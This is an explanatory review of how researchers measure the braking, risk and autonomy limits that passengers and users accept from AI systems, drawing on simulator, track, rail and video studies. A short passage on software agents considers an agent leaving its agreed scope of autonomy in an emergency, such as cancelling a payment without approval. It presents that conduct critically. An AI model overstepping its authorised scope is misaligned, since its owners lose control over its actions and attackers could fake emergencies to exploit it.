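# Finding out what behaviour people will accept from an AI in routine and emergency situations

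## What is being measured, and whose answer counts

AI systems now drive cars, move robots through homes and warehouses, and carry out tasks on people's computers. Each needs limits on how abruptly it may act, how much danger it may create and how much it may do without asking. People want different limits in emergencies than in ordinary conditions. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car would complain if it braked late and hard at a red light and threw her against the seat belt. But if a child ran into the road, she would want the car to brake as hard as it could, and she would be appalled to learn that it had held back for her comfort.

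Her limit at the red light is a threshold, the level of some behaviour beyond which a person no longer accepts it. Engineers often express braking in g, the acceleration of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), so a passenger who objects to anything harder than a quarter of that has a threshold of 0.25 g. People also have thresholds for other behaviours, such as how close a delivery robot may come to a pedestrian or how much money a software agent may spend without asking. A comfort threshold is the level at which a behaviour becomes unpleasant, whether or not it is dangerous. A stop at 0.4 g on an empty road endangers nobody but can still exceed it. Comfort also depends on jerk, which is how quickly acceleration changes. A car that reaches 0.4 g in half a second feels rougher than one that takes two seconds.

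A situation is routine when no serious harm is imminent, as at the red light. It is an emergency when serious harm is likely unless someone or something acts quickly, as when the child runs out. People's interests can still conflict in routine situations. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car nearing a crosswalk with poor visibility, where slowing down protects pedestrians but holds up traffic.

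A user is a person the AI serves, such as the passenger or the owner of a software agent. A bystander is a person the AI affects who did not choose to use it, such as the child or someone who receives an email that a software agent wrote.

### Five passengers and one braking limit

Thresholds differ between people. The five passengers below are invented, and so are their limits.

| Passenger | Hardest braking accepted at a red light | Hardest braking accepted when a child runs out |
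|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.15 g | 0.9 g |
| Ben | 0.20 g | 0.6 g |
| Chloe | 0.25 g | 0.8 g |
| Dev | 0.30 g | 0.9 g |
| Eva | 0.40 g | 0.7 g |

Suppose a designer lets the car brake at up to 0.25 g for red lights, and the car regularly does so. Chloe, Dev and Eva accept this; Ana and Ben do not. The acceptance share, which is the proportion of people who accept a behaviour at a given level, is three in five, or 60%. For a group of n people and a level x:

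acceptance share at x = (number of people whose threshold is at least x) ÷ n

The share can only fall or stay the same as x rises. A designer who wants 80% of these passengers to be content must limit braking to 0.20 g, and one who wants all of them to be content must limit it to 0.15 g and start slowing much earlier for every light. Using the average red-light limit, 0.26 g, does not avoid this choice, because only Dev and Eva accept braking that hard. A claim that "passengers accept 0.25 g" is therefore incomplete without the share of passengers who do.

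The passengers rank differently in the emergency column than in the first column. Ana is the most sensitive passenger at a red light but among the most tolerant when a child is in the road, and Eva is roughly the reverse. Studies of emergency braking would need to test whether real people vary in this way. If they do, a designer cannot calculate the emergency limits by multiplying the routine ones by a constant.

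The right acceptance share may also change with the situation. A car's stopping distance under constant braking is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. From 50 km/h, a car braking at 0.6 g, which all five passengers accept, stops in about 16 metres. At 0.8 g, which Ben and Eva object to, it stops in about 12 metres. In an emergency, few people would give up those four metres to spare Ben and Eva the discomfort, but at the red light the shorter stop has no comparable benefit.

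Designers have to get such numbers through elicitation, which is any procedure for finding out what people want or will accept, such as giving passengers a button to press when the braking becomes unpleasant. The result may be a stated preference, which a person reports in answer to a question or hypothetical choice, as when Ben ticks "gentle" on a questionnaire. Or it may be a revealed preference, which a researcher infers from what a person does when the consequences are real, as when Ben switches off the car's "brisk" setting after a week of commuting.

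The UK government's *Green Book* (2026) tells officials how to value things that have no market price, such as green space. It advises them to use stated preferences (what people say in surveys) only where robust revealed preferences (what people actually choose) are unavailable, because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. Revealed preferences are hard to get for emergencies, because most passengers have never been through one in a self-driving car and it would be wrong to stage a real one.

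It also matters whether people answer before or after they have tried the technology. *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2023) cites an older convention that uses "acceptability" for judgements made beforehand and "acceptance" for attitudes afterwards. If Ben has never ridden in an automated car, his tick on the questionnaire is a judgement of acceptability.

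### How harsh, how risky, and whether to act at all

Discussions of what people will accept from an AI tend to mix up three questions: how harsh a behaviour people will accept, how much risk they will accept, and whether they want an AI to act at all.

A comfortable ride can be very risky. For example, a car can pass a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare so smoothly that a passenger reading a book notices nothing. A sharp stop on an empty road is uncomfortable and may feel dangerous, but the risk is low. Perceived risk is how dangerous a situation feels to a person, which can differ from the real danger. Nordhoff and colleagues likewise separate the subjective feeling of safety from objective safety, which researchers often study through crashes per distance driven. A passenger who presses the button during a hard stop may be reporting discomfort, fear or a correct judgement that something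 was wrong, and a designer cannot tell which from the button press alone.

A risk threshold is the highest chance and size of harm that a person will accept in a given situation. A passenger might accept a one in a thousand chance of a bruised shoulder to avoid hitting a child, but refuse the same chance to save ten seconds on the journey. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued that accepting a risk is always a choice between alternatives, so there is "no single all-purpose number" for the risk a society accepts. They also warned that people may not have settled preferences on new and complex matters, and that small details of how a question is asked can sway the values they express. If a designer asks passengers for their maximum acceptable chance of injury without stating the alternative, it is unclear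 what their answers would mean.

The remaining question is whether people permit the AI to make the decision. Someone may accept very hard braking from a human driver but not want a computer to decide on it. Permission is easier to study in software agents, because there is often time to ask. For example, an agent that manages a household's bills might detect that €2,400 will leave in ten minutes for an account the household has never paid before, in a pattern that resembles fraud. Holding the payment for an hour would be a mild response, cancelling it would be harsher, and freezing the whole account harsher still. The risk is that the agent could be wrong whether it steps in or lets the payment go. Permission is a separate matter. One owner may want the agent to cancel at once, while another wants only a phone call. That call has to come before the money leaves. *When Agents Act Unwatched*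 (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a checkpoint shown after the payment has gone through records consent too late.

An emergency can push these answers in opposite directions. The owner who would normally be furious about a frozen account may welcome it during a theft, so tolerance of harshness goes up. The same owner may want the agent to do *less* on its own initiative, because a large sum is at stake and a mistake could be hard to undo. But a passenger, who has no chance to approve a stop in the half second before a collision, may well prefer a car that brakes without asking. A survey that asks only whether an AI should "do more" in an emergency combines tolerance of harshness with tolerance of initiative. If one rises and the other falls, the result could show an increase, a decrease or no change.

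### Users, bystanders and the people who speak for others

So far, the answers have come mostly from users rather than from other people the AI's behaviour could affect, such as a child in the road. This is partly because researchers tend to think only about the AI and the person it serves. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that the concept of an agent in computer science involves two parties, the agent and the person who sets its objective, whereas the law of agency involves three: the principal (the person for whom the agent acts), the agent, and the third party it deals with. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar criticism of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Researchers have traditionally framed alignment as getting one AI agent to pursue one person's goals reliably, which leaves out harm to everyone else.

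Some developers now include third parties in their guidance for models. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes "principals", whose instructions a model should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should give weight to but whose orders it need not follow. This is close to the distinction between users and bystanders, although Anthropic's principals also include the company and the businesses that build products on its models.

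Someone else may state preferences on a user's behalf. For example, a daughter might book a self-driving taxi for her elderly father and pick the brisk setting, but he is the one who feels the braking. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) draws the same distinction in healthcare, between a caregiver who tells an AI their own preferences and the patient who bears the consequences. In software, Shi and DiFranzo mention a booking agent that cancels travel for another passenger.

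The suspicious payment shows how much difference a bystander can make. Suppose real fraud would cost the owner €2,400, and wrongly cancelling a genuine payment would cost the owner €100 in fees and trouble. Cancelling then lowers the owner's expected cost if the chance of fraud exceeds 100 ÷ (100 + 2,400), or 4%. Now suppose that the unfamiliar account, if genuine, belongs to a new landlord who would lose €500 because the rent came late. A false alarm then costs the two of them €600, and the break-even chance rises to 600 ÷ (600 + 2,400), or 20%. If the agent puts the chance of fraud at 10%, cancelling is better for the owner but worse for the two of them combined. Adding up the costs is only one way to settle such a conflict between people, and it is contestable, but leaving the landlord out also settles it, in the owner's favour. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, held that nobody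 should determine whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed to it.

### Why this is an alignment problem

A single fixed braking limit will be wrong in either routine or emergency driving. If the car may never brake harder than 0.25 g, it needs about 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and it will still be travelling at roughly 35 km/h when it reaches a child who was 20 metres ahead. If the designer raises the limit to 0.8 g everywhere, the car can brake that hard at a red light. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, also found this trade-off in simulated traffic, where tighter comfort limits raised collisions. The specification (the written or coded statement of how the system should behave) therefore needs at least two limits. It also needs a trigger, which is the condition that switches the system from its routine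 limits to its emergency limits, such as the detection of a person in the car's path.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, gives a real example of a firm limit for software agents. In the October 2025 version, the assistant and the user agree on a "scope of autonomy" that covers what the assistant may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. The assistant must stay within that scope even when leaving it seems to be in the user's best interest; it should notify the user and ask. An agent authorised to pay bills but not to cancel payments would have to send a message and wait, even if the owner is asleep and the money leaves in ten minutes.

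Such strictness prevents costly surprises, and an agent that drops its limits whenever it detects an emergency gives criminals a reason to fake one. But the law makes a narrow exception for human agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions "agency of necessity", in which authority arises in certain circumstances without the principal's consent. The *Model Spec* leaves room for a different solution, in which the owner includes the emergency in the agreed scope beforehand, for example with the instruction "cancel anything above €1,000 to a new account if I do not reply within five minutes". Writing that instruction well requires eliciting what the owner would want.

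The person specifying the system is also rarely the person affected by it. A human driver who brakes too hard feels it and can brake more gently at the next light. Suryana and colleagues point out that human drivers handle conflicts case by case, using intuition and experience, while the makers of automated vehicles have to encode the trade-off for every vehicle at once. An engineer who chooses 0.25 g chooses it for Ana and Ben, whom the engineer will never meet, and for anyone who steps off the kerb.

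LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that it makes no sense to call a system aligned without saying for whom and to what degree. LaCroix expects the most serious failures where the people who build, sell or use a system are not the people it affects. On this view, a braking limit that 95% of passengers like could still be badly misaligned for pedestrians, and a survey of passengers would not reveal it. Most designers would still begin with passengers, since they are easy to find and will usually say when a ride is uncomfortable.

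## Measuring passengers' comfort on an ordinary ride

A designer setting a braking limit for routine stops at red lights needs to know where discomfort begins, because the limit belongs near that point. In *Thresholds, comfort and maximum acceptability of horizontal accelerations associated with car driving*, Wertheim and Hogema reviewed the research on this question for the Dutch transport ministry. They distinguished between the acceleration that people can just notice, the acceleration that stops being comfortable, and the most that people will accept.

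Researchers can study discomfort caused by motion alone while passengers keep their eyes closed, but to study perceived risk, they have to show passengers something that might worry them.

### Rating pushes with eyes closed

De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023, *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*) measured the effect of motion alone by putting 23 university staff and students in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform. The participants closed their eyes, kept their hands in their laps and wore a neck collar and a seat belt. The platform gave each participant 136 short pushes forwards, backwards, left or right. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s² (about 0.04 to 0.2 g) and peak jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³. For comparison, only 1% of the accelerations in the researchers' recordings of driving in The Hague exceeded 2.2 m/s².

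After each push the participant gave a number for how uncomfortable it had been, a method that psychologists call magnitude estimation. The researchers had begun with a few average pushes and told participants to call these 100, so that a push twice as uncomfortable would get 200 and one half as uncomfortable would get 50. This picks up small differences, but it does not show whether a 100 is acceptable, and people use the numbers differently. At the end, each participant therefore also wrote down the number they would give to each of seven labels, from "excellent" (1) through "so-so" (4) to "terrible" (7). For each person the researchers then fitted a power function:

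rating = a × (label number)^b

The median value of b was 1.33. When b is above 1, each step towards "terrible" adds more points than the step before. Running the function backwards turns any rating into a position on the scale of labels:

label number = (rating ÷ a)^(1/b)

If Chloe, one of the invented passengers above, had a = 20 and b = 1.33, her 100 would become 3.4, between "good" and "so-so". Her 200 would become 5.6, between "bad" and "very bad".

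Stronger pushes felt worse to 22 of the 23 participants, and peak acceleration predicted discomfort better than anything else the researchers varied. The table gives the highest peak acceleration, in m/s², that a typical participant would still put under each label. The values are for smooth (sinusoidal) pushes with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³.

| Label | Pushed forwards | Pushed backwards | Pushed sideways |
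|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

De Winkel and colleagues suggest using the upper end of "so-so" as the limit of acceptable acceleration. For a forward push, that limit is 1.23 m/s², or an eighth of g. They had expected people to tolerate less in the other directions, because the backrest supports the body when a car speeds up, while the seat does less to hold it sideways or when the car slows. Braking corresponds most closely to a backward push. However, every push reversed halfway through, so even a forward one ended with the platform slowing down, which makes the comparison between directions imperfect. A long stop might separate the directions more clearly.

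On average, participants found pushes with higher jerk slightly more comfortable, although most engineers would expect a sudden push to feel worse than a gradual one with the same peak acceleration. This is probably because the pushes with higher jerk were also shorter. A sinusoidal push with peak acceleration A and peak jerk J lasts 2πA ÷ J. At a peak acceleration of 1.1 m/s², that is 0.86 seconds for a jerk of 8 m/s³ and 0.46 seconds for 15 m/s³. Participants also preferred triangular pushes, in which acceleration rises and falls in straight lines. These last 4A ÷ J, about a third less than sinusoidal pushes with the same peaks.

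People disagreed about jerk more than about acceleration. Higher jerk made the pushes more comfortable for 12 participants and less comfortable for six. Some said afterwards that the shortest pushes were over too quickly to matter, while others disliked the stronger kick. These results do not mean that a car should brake abruptly, because the push in a real stop lasts longer than half a second. De Winkel and colleagues did not test a sudden onset followed by steady deceleration, which is typical of emergency braking, and they do not rule out that high jerk makes such a stop worse.

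The boundaries in the table describe one typical person, so a designer cannot use them to tell what share of passengers would accept a given acceleration. The researchers calculated them from the median of the participants' individual results, at log-odds of 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance that this typical person would choose the label or a better one. The highest forward boundary, 2.12 m/s², is an extrapolation, because it is higher than the acceleration of any push in the experiment.

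### Trains, filters and standards

Railway research does give the share of passengers who report discomfort. In Förstberg's (2000) study of Swedish train passengers, as reported in the introduction to de Winkel and colleagues' paper, 20% reported discomfort when peak sideways acceleration reached 0.84 m/s², and 50% did at 1.18 m/s². (Later in the paper, they credit the 0.84 figure to an earlier Swedish study by Andersson and Nilstam.) The acceptance share therefore fell from 80% to 50% as the acceleration rose by only 40%. The sideways "so-so" limit from the simulator, 0.98 m/s², lies between these two values, which is encouraging given how different a train is from a car simulator.

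The results for jerk are much harder to reconcile. Förstberg's thresholds were 0.42 m/s³ at 20% discomfort and 0.6 m/s³ at 50%, and a 1976 review of public transport studies put the limit near 2.9 m/s³. The simulator participants experienced 15 m/s³. Duration explains part of the gap, and so does the way the researchers processed their measurements.

Engineers rarely calculate jerk from an accelerometer's raw signal, because the calculation magnifies noise. They filter the signal first, which can remove fast changes that passengers felt. Suppose a train's sideways acceleration rises steadily from 0 to 1 m/s² in a tenth of a second and then stays there, so the jerk during the rise is 10 m/s³. If an engineer first replaces each reading with the average over one second, the rise takes 1.1 seconds and the jerk never exceeds 1 m/s³. If half the passengers complained about this ride, the 50% threshold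 would be 10 m/s³ in a report that used the raw signal and 1 m/s³ in a report that used the filtered one.

With a different combination of filters, Förstberg's thresholds changed to 0.52 m/s² for acceleration and 1.18 m/s³ for jerk. A specification that copies a jerk limit therefore has to include the filter too, or the car will apply a different limit from the one passengers accepted.

ISO 2631, the international standard on human exposure to vibration, includes a method for predicting discomfort from a vibration's frequency and strength. When de Winkel and colleagues applied it to their data, it explained only about 24% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings. It predicted that discomfort would rise with frequency, but their participants had reported the opposite. The same standard's model of shocks to the spine explained 61%. The researchers' own statistical model explained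 75%, but they had fitted it to these same ratings and included the direction of the push.

Another standard, ISO 22179, covers adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Its braking limit is 3.5 to 5 m/s², depending on speed. That is three to four times the "so-so" limit for a backward push, and the standard gives no empirical grounds for the numbers. Peng, Wei and colleagues suggest in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* that cruise control limits may also be the wrong model for self-driving cars, because people have different degrees of control in the two kinds of car.

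### Stopping a real car

On a test track, passengers can feel a whole stop and see what the car is stopping for. Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, drove 36 people around a closed German track in an automated VW Golf. The car slowed for two bends, a speed-limit sign and a stop sign, using one of three braking patterns:

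- **One-step:** the braking built up steadily to 1.0 m/s², with a jerk of 0.6 m/s³.
- **Gentle two-step:** the car slowed at 0.5 m/s² for two seconds and then at up to 1.0 m/s², with a jerk of only 0.3 m/s³ between the two.
- **Sharp two-step:** the car began in the same way but then went up to 1.5 m/s², with a jerk of 0.6 m/s³.

The two-step patterns imitated a professional chauffeur, who would lift off the accelerator, coast for about two seconds and then brake.

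Participants rated each manoeuvre from 1 (uncomfortable) to 7 (comfortable). Every pattern averaged above 6, with no statistically significant differences between them. But a preference emerged when Horn and colleagues asked people to rank the patterns. The gentle two-step pattern came first most often, significantly more often than the sharp one but not significantly more often than the one-step pattern. In interviews about their preferences, some participants called the sharp pattern "jerky" or "risky", and nobody described the gentle one this way. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the smallest jerk people can notice is about 0.53 m/s³, so many participants may not have felt the gentle pattern's second stage begin.

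Participants made the same trips again while playing a game on a phone. Half of the 34 whose answers the researchers analysed said the game distracted them so much that they barely noticed the car's movements, and 11 could not tell at least two of the patterns apart. But six people said the bends disturbed them while they played, and the paper cites earlier work in which distracted passengers found strong movements less comfortable than attentive ones did, so it may not be acceptable for a car to brake harder when its passengers are busy.

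The hardest braking in that study was 1.5 m/s², which was the gentlest setting in *Balancing comfort and efficiency* (Carlowitz, Madigan, Goodridge et al., 2026). In the 2026 study, 41 people rode in a real automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s² for crosswalks and blind intersections. Passengers generally preferred the low and medium settings, but they accepted 3.5 m/s² when a pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly.

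These passengers were content with braking that the simulator participants would have called "terrible". The most obvious explanation is that they could see the road. People in the simulator had complained that not being able to predict the pushes was itself unpleasant. The two groups also had different tasks, and a person can label a stop "bad" and still accept it. People may also judge each stop partly against the others they feel that day. A setting of 1.5 m/s² was the harsh option on one track and the mild option on the other, and on both tracks people leaned towards the milder options. If people do judge stops this way, a study with a narrow range of settings will produce a threshold somewhere inside that range.

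The discrepancy affects how early a car has to brake. A car travelling at 50 km/h and limited to the simulator figure of 1.13 m/s² would have to start braking 85 metres before a red light, more than twice the distance it needs at 2.5 m/s² (about 0.25 g). Braking that early would annoy the drivers behind it.

Both track studies also found that the acceptable level depends on the situation. Horn and colleagues got their highest ratings at the stop sign, where some passengers wanted a brisk stop so they could get going again. Carlowitz and colleagues found that passengers tolerated harder braking when a pedestrian became visible late, a situation much less urgent than a child directly in front of the car. Routine driving alone may therefore need several comfort limits.

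Peng and colleagues had 24 people ride through 24 sections of a simulated British road in three driving styles and rate each section for comfort on one day and for naturalness on another. Two styles, one defensive and one aggressive, were copied from human drivers. The third came from a machine-learning system that planned only one second ahead and kept close to the middle of the lane, whereas human drivers tended to cut the curves. Sideways and turning movements clearly affected comfort, while braking and acceleration mattered less. Passengers also gave better ratings when the car's speed and lane position resembled their own driving, although that does not show that people want a car to drive exactly as they do. Each human style came from one person, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the style and how much to the individual driver.

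### Feeling unsafe when the motion is the same

Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, tested whether passengers' comfort depends only on the car's motion. They put 32 people in a moving simulator that replayed recordings from a real car. The car took a bend and stopped at a stop sign, either calmly or in a more dynamic style. On some runs a pedestrian crossed in front of it, but the car's motion up to the moment it stopped was the same with and without the pedestrian. Participants rated their comfort throughout by turning a knob, from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) through 5 (neutral) to 10 (extremely comfortable).

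The pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort when the car drove in the dynamic style, but made no significant difference in the calm style. The researchers explain this by saying that perceived risk depends on both how likely a bad outcome seems and how bad it would be. Overshooting the stop line could kill a pedestrian but would only be embarrassing on an empty road. Comfort generally recovered once the car had stopped, and some participants said that seeing the calm car brake in good time for the pedestrian increased their trust in it. A braking limit that people accept on an empty track may therefore be too high at a busy crosswalk, unless the car also starts braking early enough to look safe.

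van Elburg and colleagues had hoped to detect such moments without asking, by filming participants' faces and classifying their expressions with software. They analysed the dynamic stop with the pedestrian, where fear was most likely, for the 24 participants with usable data. Fifteen showed no detectable reaction at all. Of the other nine, eight looked happy at some point, usually after the pedestrian had crossed, perhaps out of relief. Fear was the rarest expression. The software is known to be weak at recognising fear, and the room was dark, but the researchers also compared the results with the videos themselves and found no visible reactions that it had missed. People can feel unsafe without showing it, so a car that watched its passengers' faces for signs of fear would miss most of their discomfort.

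Skin conductance, which rises when sweat glands become active, was more informative. A simple classifier using the largest peak in each run could tell calm drives from dynamic ones 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the position of the knob. Its average error on held-back data, on the ten-point scale, was 1.33 points using the car's accelerations alone, 1.66 using skin conductance alone, and 1.35 using both. Adding skin conductance to the acceleration data therefore did not reduce the average error, though it raised the share of predictions within an acceptable margin from 63% to 65%.

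That comparison makes motion data look like a better predictor than it is. Every participant felt the same recorded drives, so the network was tested on motions nearly identical to those it had learned from. A model that uses only acceleration also predicts the same discomfort with and without the pedestrian until the car has stopped, but in the dynamic style the knob ratings differed before then. Skin conductance at least varies between people on the same ride. When the researchers trained the network on skin conductance from all but one participant and tested it on the one left out, its predictions correlated positively with the knob ratings for all 14 people they tested this way, and significantly for 11.

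### A moment of alarm or a long unease

A single rating can also fail to show how long a passenger felt unsafe. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, showed 2,164 people online videos of an automated car on a motorway and collected 141,628 ratings. In some videos the car ahead braked hard. In others a car merged or changed lanes in front, or the automated car had to merge. Each video consisted of six-second clips, and after each clip the viewer rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10.

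The researchers then estimated how perceived risk had risen and fallen within each clip. They assumed that it rises around known events, such as the moment another car brakes, and then fades. They took the shape of the rise and fall from a separate simulator study in which 25 people had rated risk continuously on a handset. For each video they looked for the curve r(t) whose highest point in each clip matched the viewer's rating. From the curve they could calculate the average perceived risk over a clip of length T:

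average perceived risk = (1/T) ∫ r(t) dt

In one clip, the automated car followed another closely the whole time. In a second clip, the car in front braked and the danger passed. The estimated peaks were almost the same, at 5.4 and 5.1, but the averages were 5.4 and 2.8. A designer who tried only to reduce the peaks would treat the two rides as equally bad, although the first passenger is uneasy for six seconds and the second is briefly startled.

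Nobody reported these averages directly, so their accuracy depends on the reconstruction method. He and colleagues checked it on nine simulator events with continuous ratings. They kept only the peak of each six-second segment and the two end points, then reconstructed the rest. The reconstructed curves differed from the real ones by 0.29 points on average (root mean square error), with a mean correlation of 0.72. That is a good result, but all nine events were of one type, a car merging and then braking hard.

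They also trained a neural network to predict the curves from the cars' positions and movements. On events not used in training, its average error was 0.51 points, against 1.62 and 2.12 for two existing physics-based formulas. The network relied more on signs of conflict, such as how fast the gap was closing and how hard the car would have to brake, while perceived risk was rising, and more on speed and the size of the gap while it was falling. Although this describes the network rather than passengers' thinking, it suggests that a car could help its passengers relax after a scare by promptly restoring a generous gap.

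### What each instrument misses

The studies used very different ways of asking, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Instrument | What it captures well | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after a manoeuvre or clip | An overall judgement, cheaply and from many people | How long the discomfort lasted; differences between rides that everyone rates highly |
| Ranking and interview | Small differences, and the reasons for them | How large the differences are; hard to collect from thousands of people |
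| Knob or slider | When comfort falls and recovers | People who forget the knob or turn it the wrong way |
| Pressure device | The build-up and peak of perceived risk | Reliability from one ride to the next |
| Skin conductance | Arousal, without asking anything | Its cause, which may be fear, nausea or mental effort |
| Pupil size and heart rate | The timing of a reaction | Its strength |
| Facial expression | Visible emotion | Most passengers who feel unsafe |

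In the simulator data that He and colleagues examined, passengers' pupils widened about 0.4 seconds before the estimated perceived risk rose, and heart rate followed that rise by about 2.5 seconds. But across the nine events, neither the largest pupil response nor the highest heart rate had a statistically reliable relationship with the highest perceived risk. A designer could use pupil size to find the moment that alarmed a passenger, but would have to ask the passenger how bad it was.

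Continuous comfort ratings can be less reliable than occasional ones. Van Elburg and colleagues cite a comparison in which people in an automated driving simulator rated their comfort either by pressing continuously on a device or by answering now and then on a smartphone. The smartphone ratings were more repeatable and less biased. Another study they cite found that the peak force with which people pressed a device agreed well with the risk they reported afterwards. To choose a single braking limit, a rating after each stop may therefore be enough, provided that the settings range from clearly pleasant to clearly unpleasant. Continuous ratings are worth the extra effort when the designer needs to know which part of a manoeuvre to change.

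### How far the results carry

Most of these experiments had between 23 and 41 participants. That can be enough to show that sideways pushes feel worse than forward ones, because each person feels both, but it is too few to estimate precisely what share of passengers would accept a given motion. If 20 out of 25 randomly chosen passengers (80%) accept a certain braking level, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 91% (a 95% confidence interval). If 80% of 2,000 passengers accepted it, the range would be 78% to 82%.

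A large sample does not correct for an experience that differs from a real ride. The 2,164 people who rated the motorway videos watched them on a screen and felt no motion, so He and colleagues warn against reading the ratings as the absolute level of risk that people would feel in a real car. Their network also made larger errors on a type of traffic situation that was missing from its training data. Adding ten examples of that situation cut the typical error by 8% to 41%, so comfort models probably need some data from each new setting.

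Simulators do move people, but not far. The platform that de Winkel and colleagues used could travel only about half a metre from its centre, so its longest push lasted about 2.5 seconds, including the reversal. A car stopping from 50 km/h at 1.23 m/s² pushes its passengers in one direction for 11 seconds. A simulated car also cannot injure a pedestrian. To keep participants engaged, van Elburg and colleagues told them, falsely, that the car might now hit the pedestrian, but the researchers suspect that people were still less afraid because they knew it was a simulation.

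Age may be the most serious gap. The average participant in the study of pushes was 29, and most were within about five years of that, so the study was unlikely to detect any effect of age. Horn and colleagues recruited people from 19 to 63 and found no link between age and comfort, but nearly everyone gave ratings close to the maximum, which left little variation for age to explain. Peng and colleagues took only healthy people under 50, so their study excluded elderly people who might ride in a self-driving taxi. Posture also matters, since the Swedish rail study by Andersson and Nilstam found that seated passengers tolerated the most acceleration and jerk, standing passengers less and walking passengers the least. A limit from any of the car studies would therefore be too high for a driverless bus with standing passengers.

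Researchers can also narrow a sample after the experiment. Van Elburg and colleagues discarded the knob data of 11 of their 32 participants for the dynamic stop without a pedestrian, mostly because their answers were inconsistent or they seemed to have misunderstood the knob. They excluded one participant altogether, partly for unrealistic scores and partly for remarking that it was normal for a car to "nudge" a pedestrian. That is sensible for a test of facial recognition software, but in a study meant to set limits, removing people because their tolerance is unusual changes the acceptance share. If a researcher discarded Ana's ratings because nobody else objected to 0.20 g, all four remaining passengers would accept it, and the reported share would rise from 80% to 100%.

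## What passengers accept in an emergency

Trains and buses rarely have seat belts, and many of their passengers stand. Transit engineers therefore had to work out long ago how hard a vehicle may brake in an emergency, weighing the risk of a collision against the risk of throwing people to the floor. They usually set one limit for ordinary stops and a higher one for emergencies. The research behind these limits is mostly about comfort, even where the purpose is safety. *Railroad Passenger Ride Safety* (1988), a US report, searched the literature on train rides and found that most criteria dealt with comfort.

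### Two limits from one comfort scale

In 1961 and 1962 Matsudaira and Matsui, who were connected with Japanese National Railways, published tests that derived both limits from the same ratings. Hoberock (1976) describes the procedure in *A Survey of Longitudinal Acceleration Comfort Studies in Ground Transportation Vehicles*. About 40 male students rode in a train that braked from 70 km/h. They closed their eyes before the braking and afterwards marked a continuous scale, which in one English version ran from "insensible" through "just sensible", "noticeable" and "slightly uncomfortable" to "very uncomfortable". The 169 tests produced about 7,000 ratings.

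Matsui set the limit for ordinary braking where "slightly uncomfortable" begins, and the limit for emergency braking where "very uncomfortable" begins. Later writers quote these limits as 0.14 g and 0.22 g for seated passengers facing forwards. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h needs about 70 metres to stop at 0.14 g and 45 metres at 0.22 g.

The 84% attached to both figures is easy to misread. For each boundary, Matsui calculated the deceleration at which the average rating reached it and the deceleration at which the average plus one standard deviation reached it.

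| Boundary | Average rating reaches it at | Average plus one standard deviation reaches it at |
|---|---|---|
| Start of "slightly uncomfortable" | 0.19 g | 0.14 g |
| Start of "very uncomfortable" | 0.30 g | 0.22 g |

If ratings follow a normal distribution, 84% of them lie below the average plus one standard deviation, so at 0.14 g about 84% of the ratings were still below "slightly uncomfortable" and about 16% had reached it. Jacobs (1980), in *Factors Contributing to the Retention of Seated Passengers During Emergency Stops*, reports that 84% of passengers began to feel slightly uncomfortable at 0.14 g, which cannot be right because the average rating did not reach discomfort until 0.19 g. Likewise, at the emergency limit of 0.22 g, about one rating in six was "very uncomfortable".

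Jacobs seems to have reversed another Japanese result. Urabe and Nomura (1964) asked about 50 students and some railway employees whether the discomfort of each stop was permissible. According to Jacobs, 90% of those sitting in an uncrowded car rated 0.22 g as the allowable limit. But in the table that Hoberock reproduces, the great majority of these riders called the discomfort at about 0.22 g *not* permissible. They were also sitting sideways, which makes braking harder to tolerate.

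Even on the correct reading, 0.22 g is a weak guide to what people accept in an emergency. The students had their eyes closed and were in no danger. Nobody asked them whether they would accept a very uncomfortable stop to avoid hitting something, and most people presumably would. The tests identified two levels of routine discomfort, and Matsui assigned the higher one to emergencies.

### Braking until people leave their seats

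Jacobs judged braking by whether passengers stayed in their seats rather than by their opinions. The US Department of Transportation wanted to know how hard a driverless transit vehicle could brake before seated passengers slid off, since this determines how closely such vehicles can safely follow one another. Jacobs fitted a transit seat into a Ford parcel van and drove it along unused airfield taxiways at 48 or 64 km/h. A hydraulic device pressed the brake pedal so that deceleration rose steadily, usually to 0.8 g. Sensors in the cushion registered when the passenger left the seat, and a loose safety harness then caught them.

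Sixty people took part across seven experiments. Jacobs chose them by body size, taking men and women from the smallest, middle and largest 15% of the population. They were told to imagine they were on public transport, and not to grab the seat or anticipate the stop. In the experiment that produced the main result, they also read magazines.

| Seat | Footrest | Half stayed seated up to | 84% stayed seated up to |
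|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted back 12° | Yes | 0.46 g | 0.36 g |
| Tilted back 12° | No | 0.43 g | 0.33 g |
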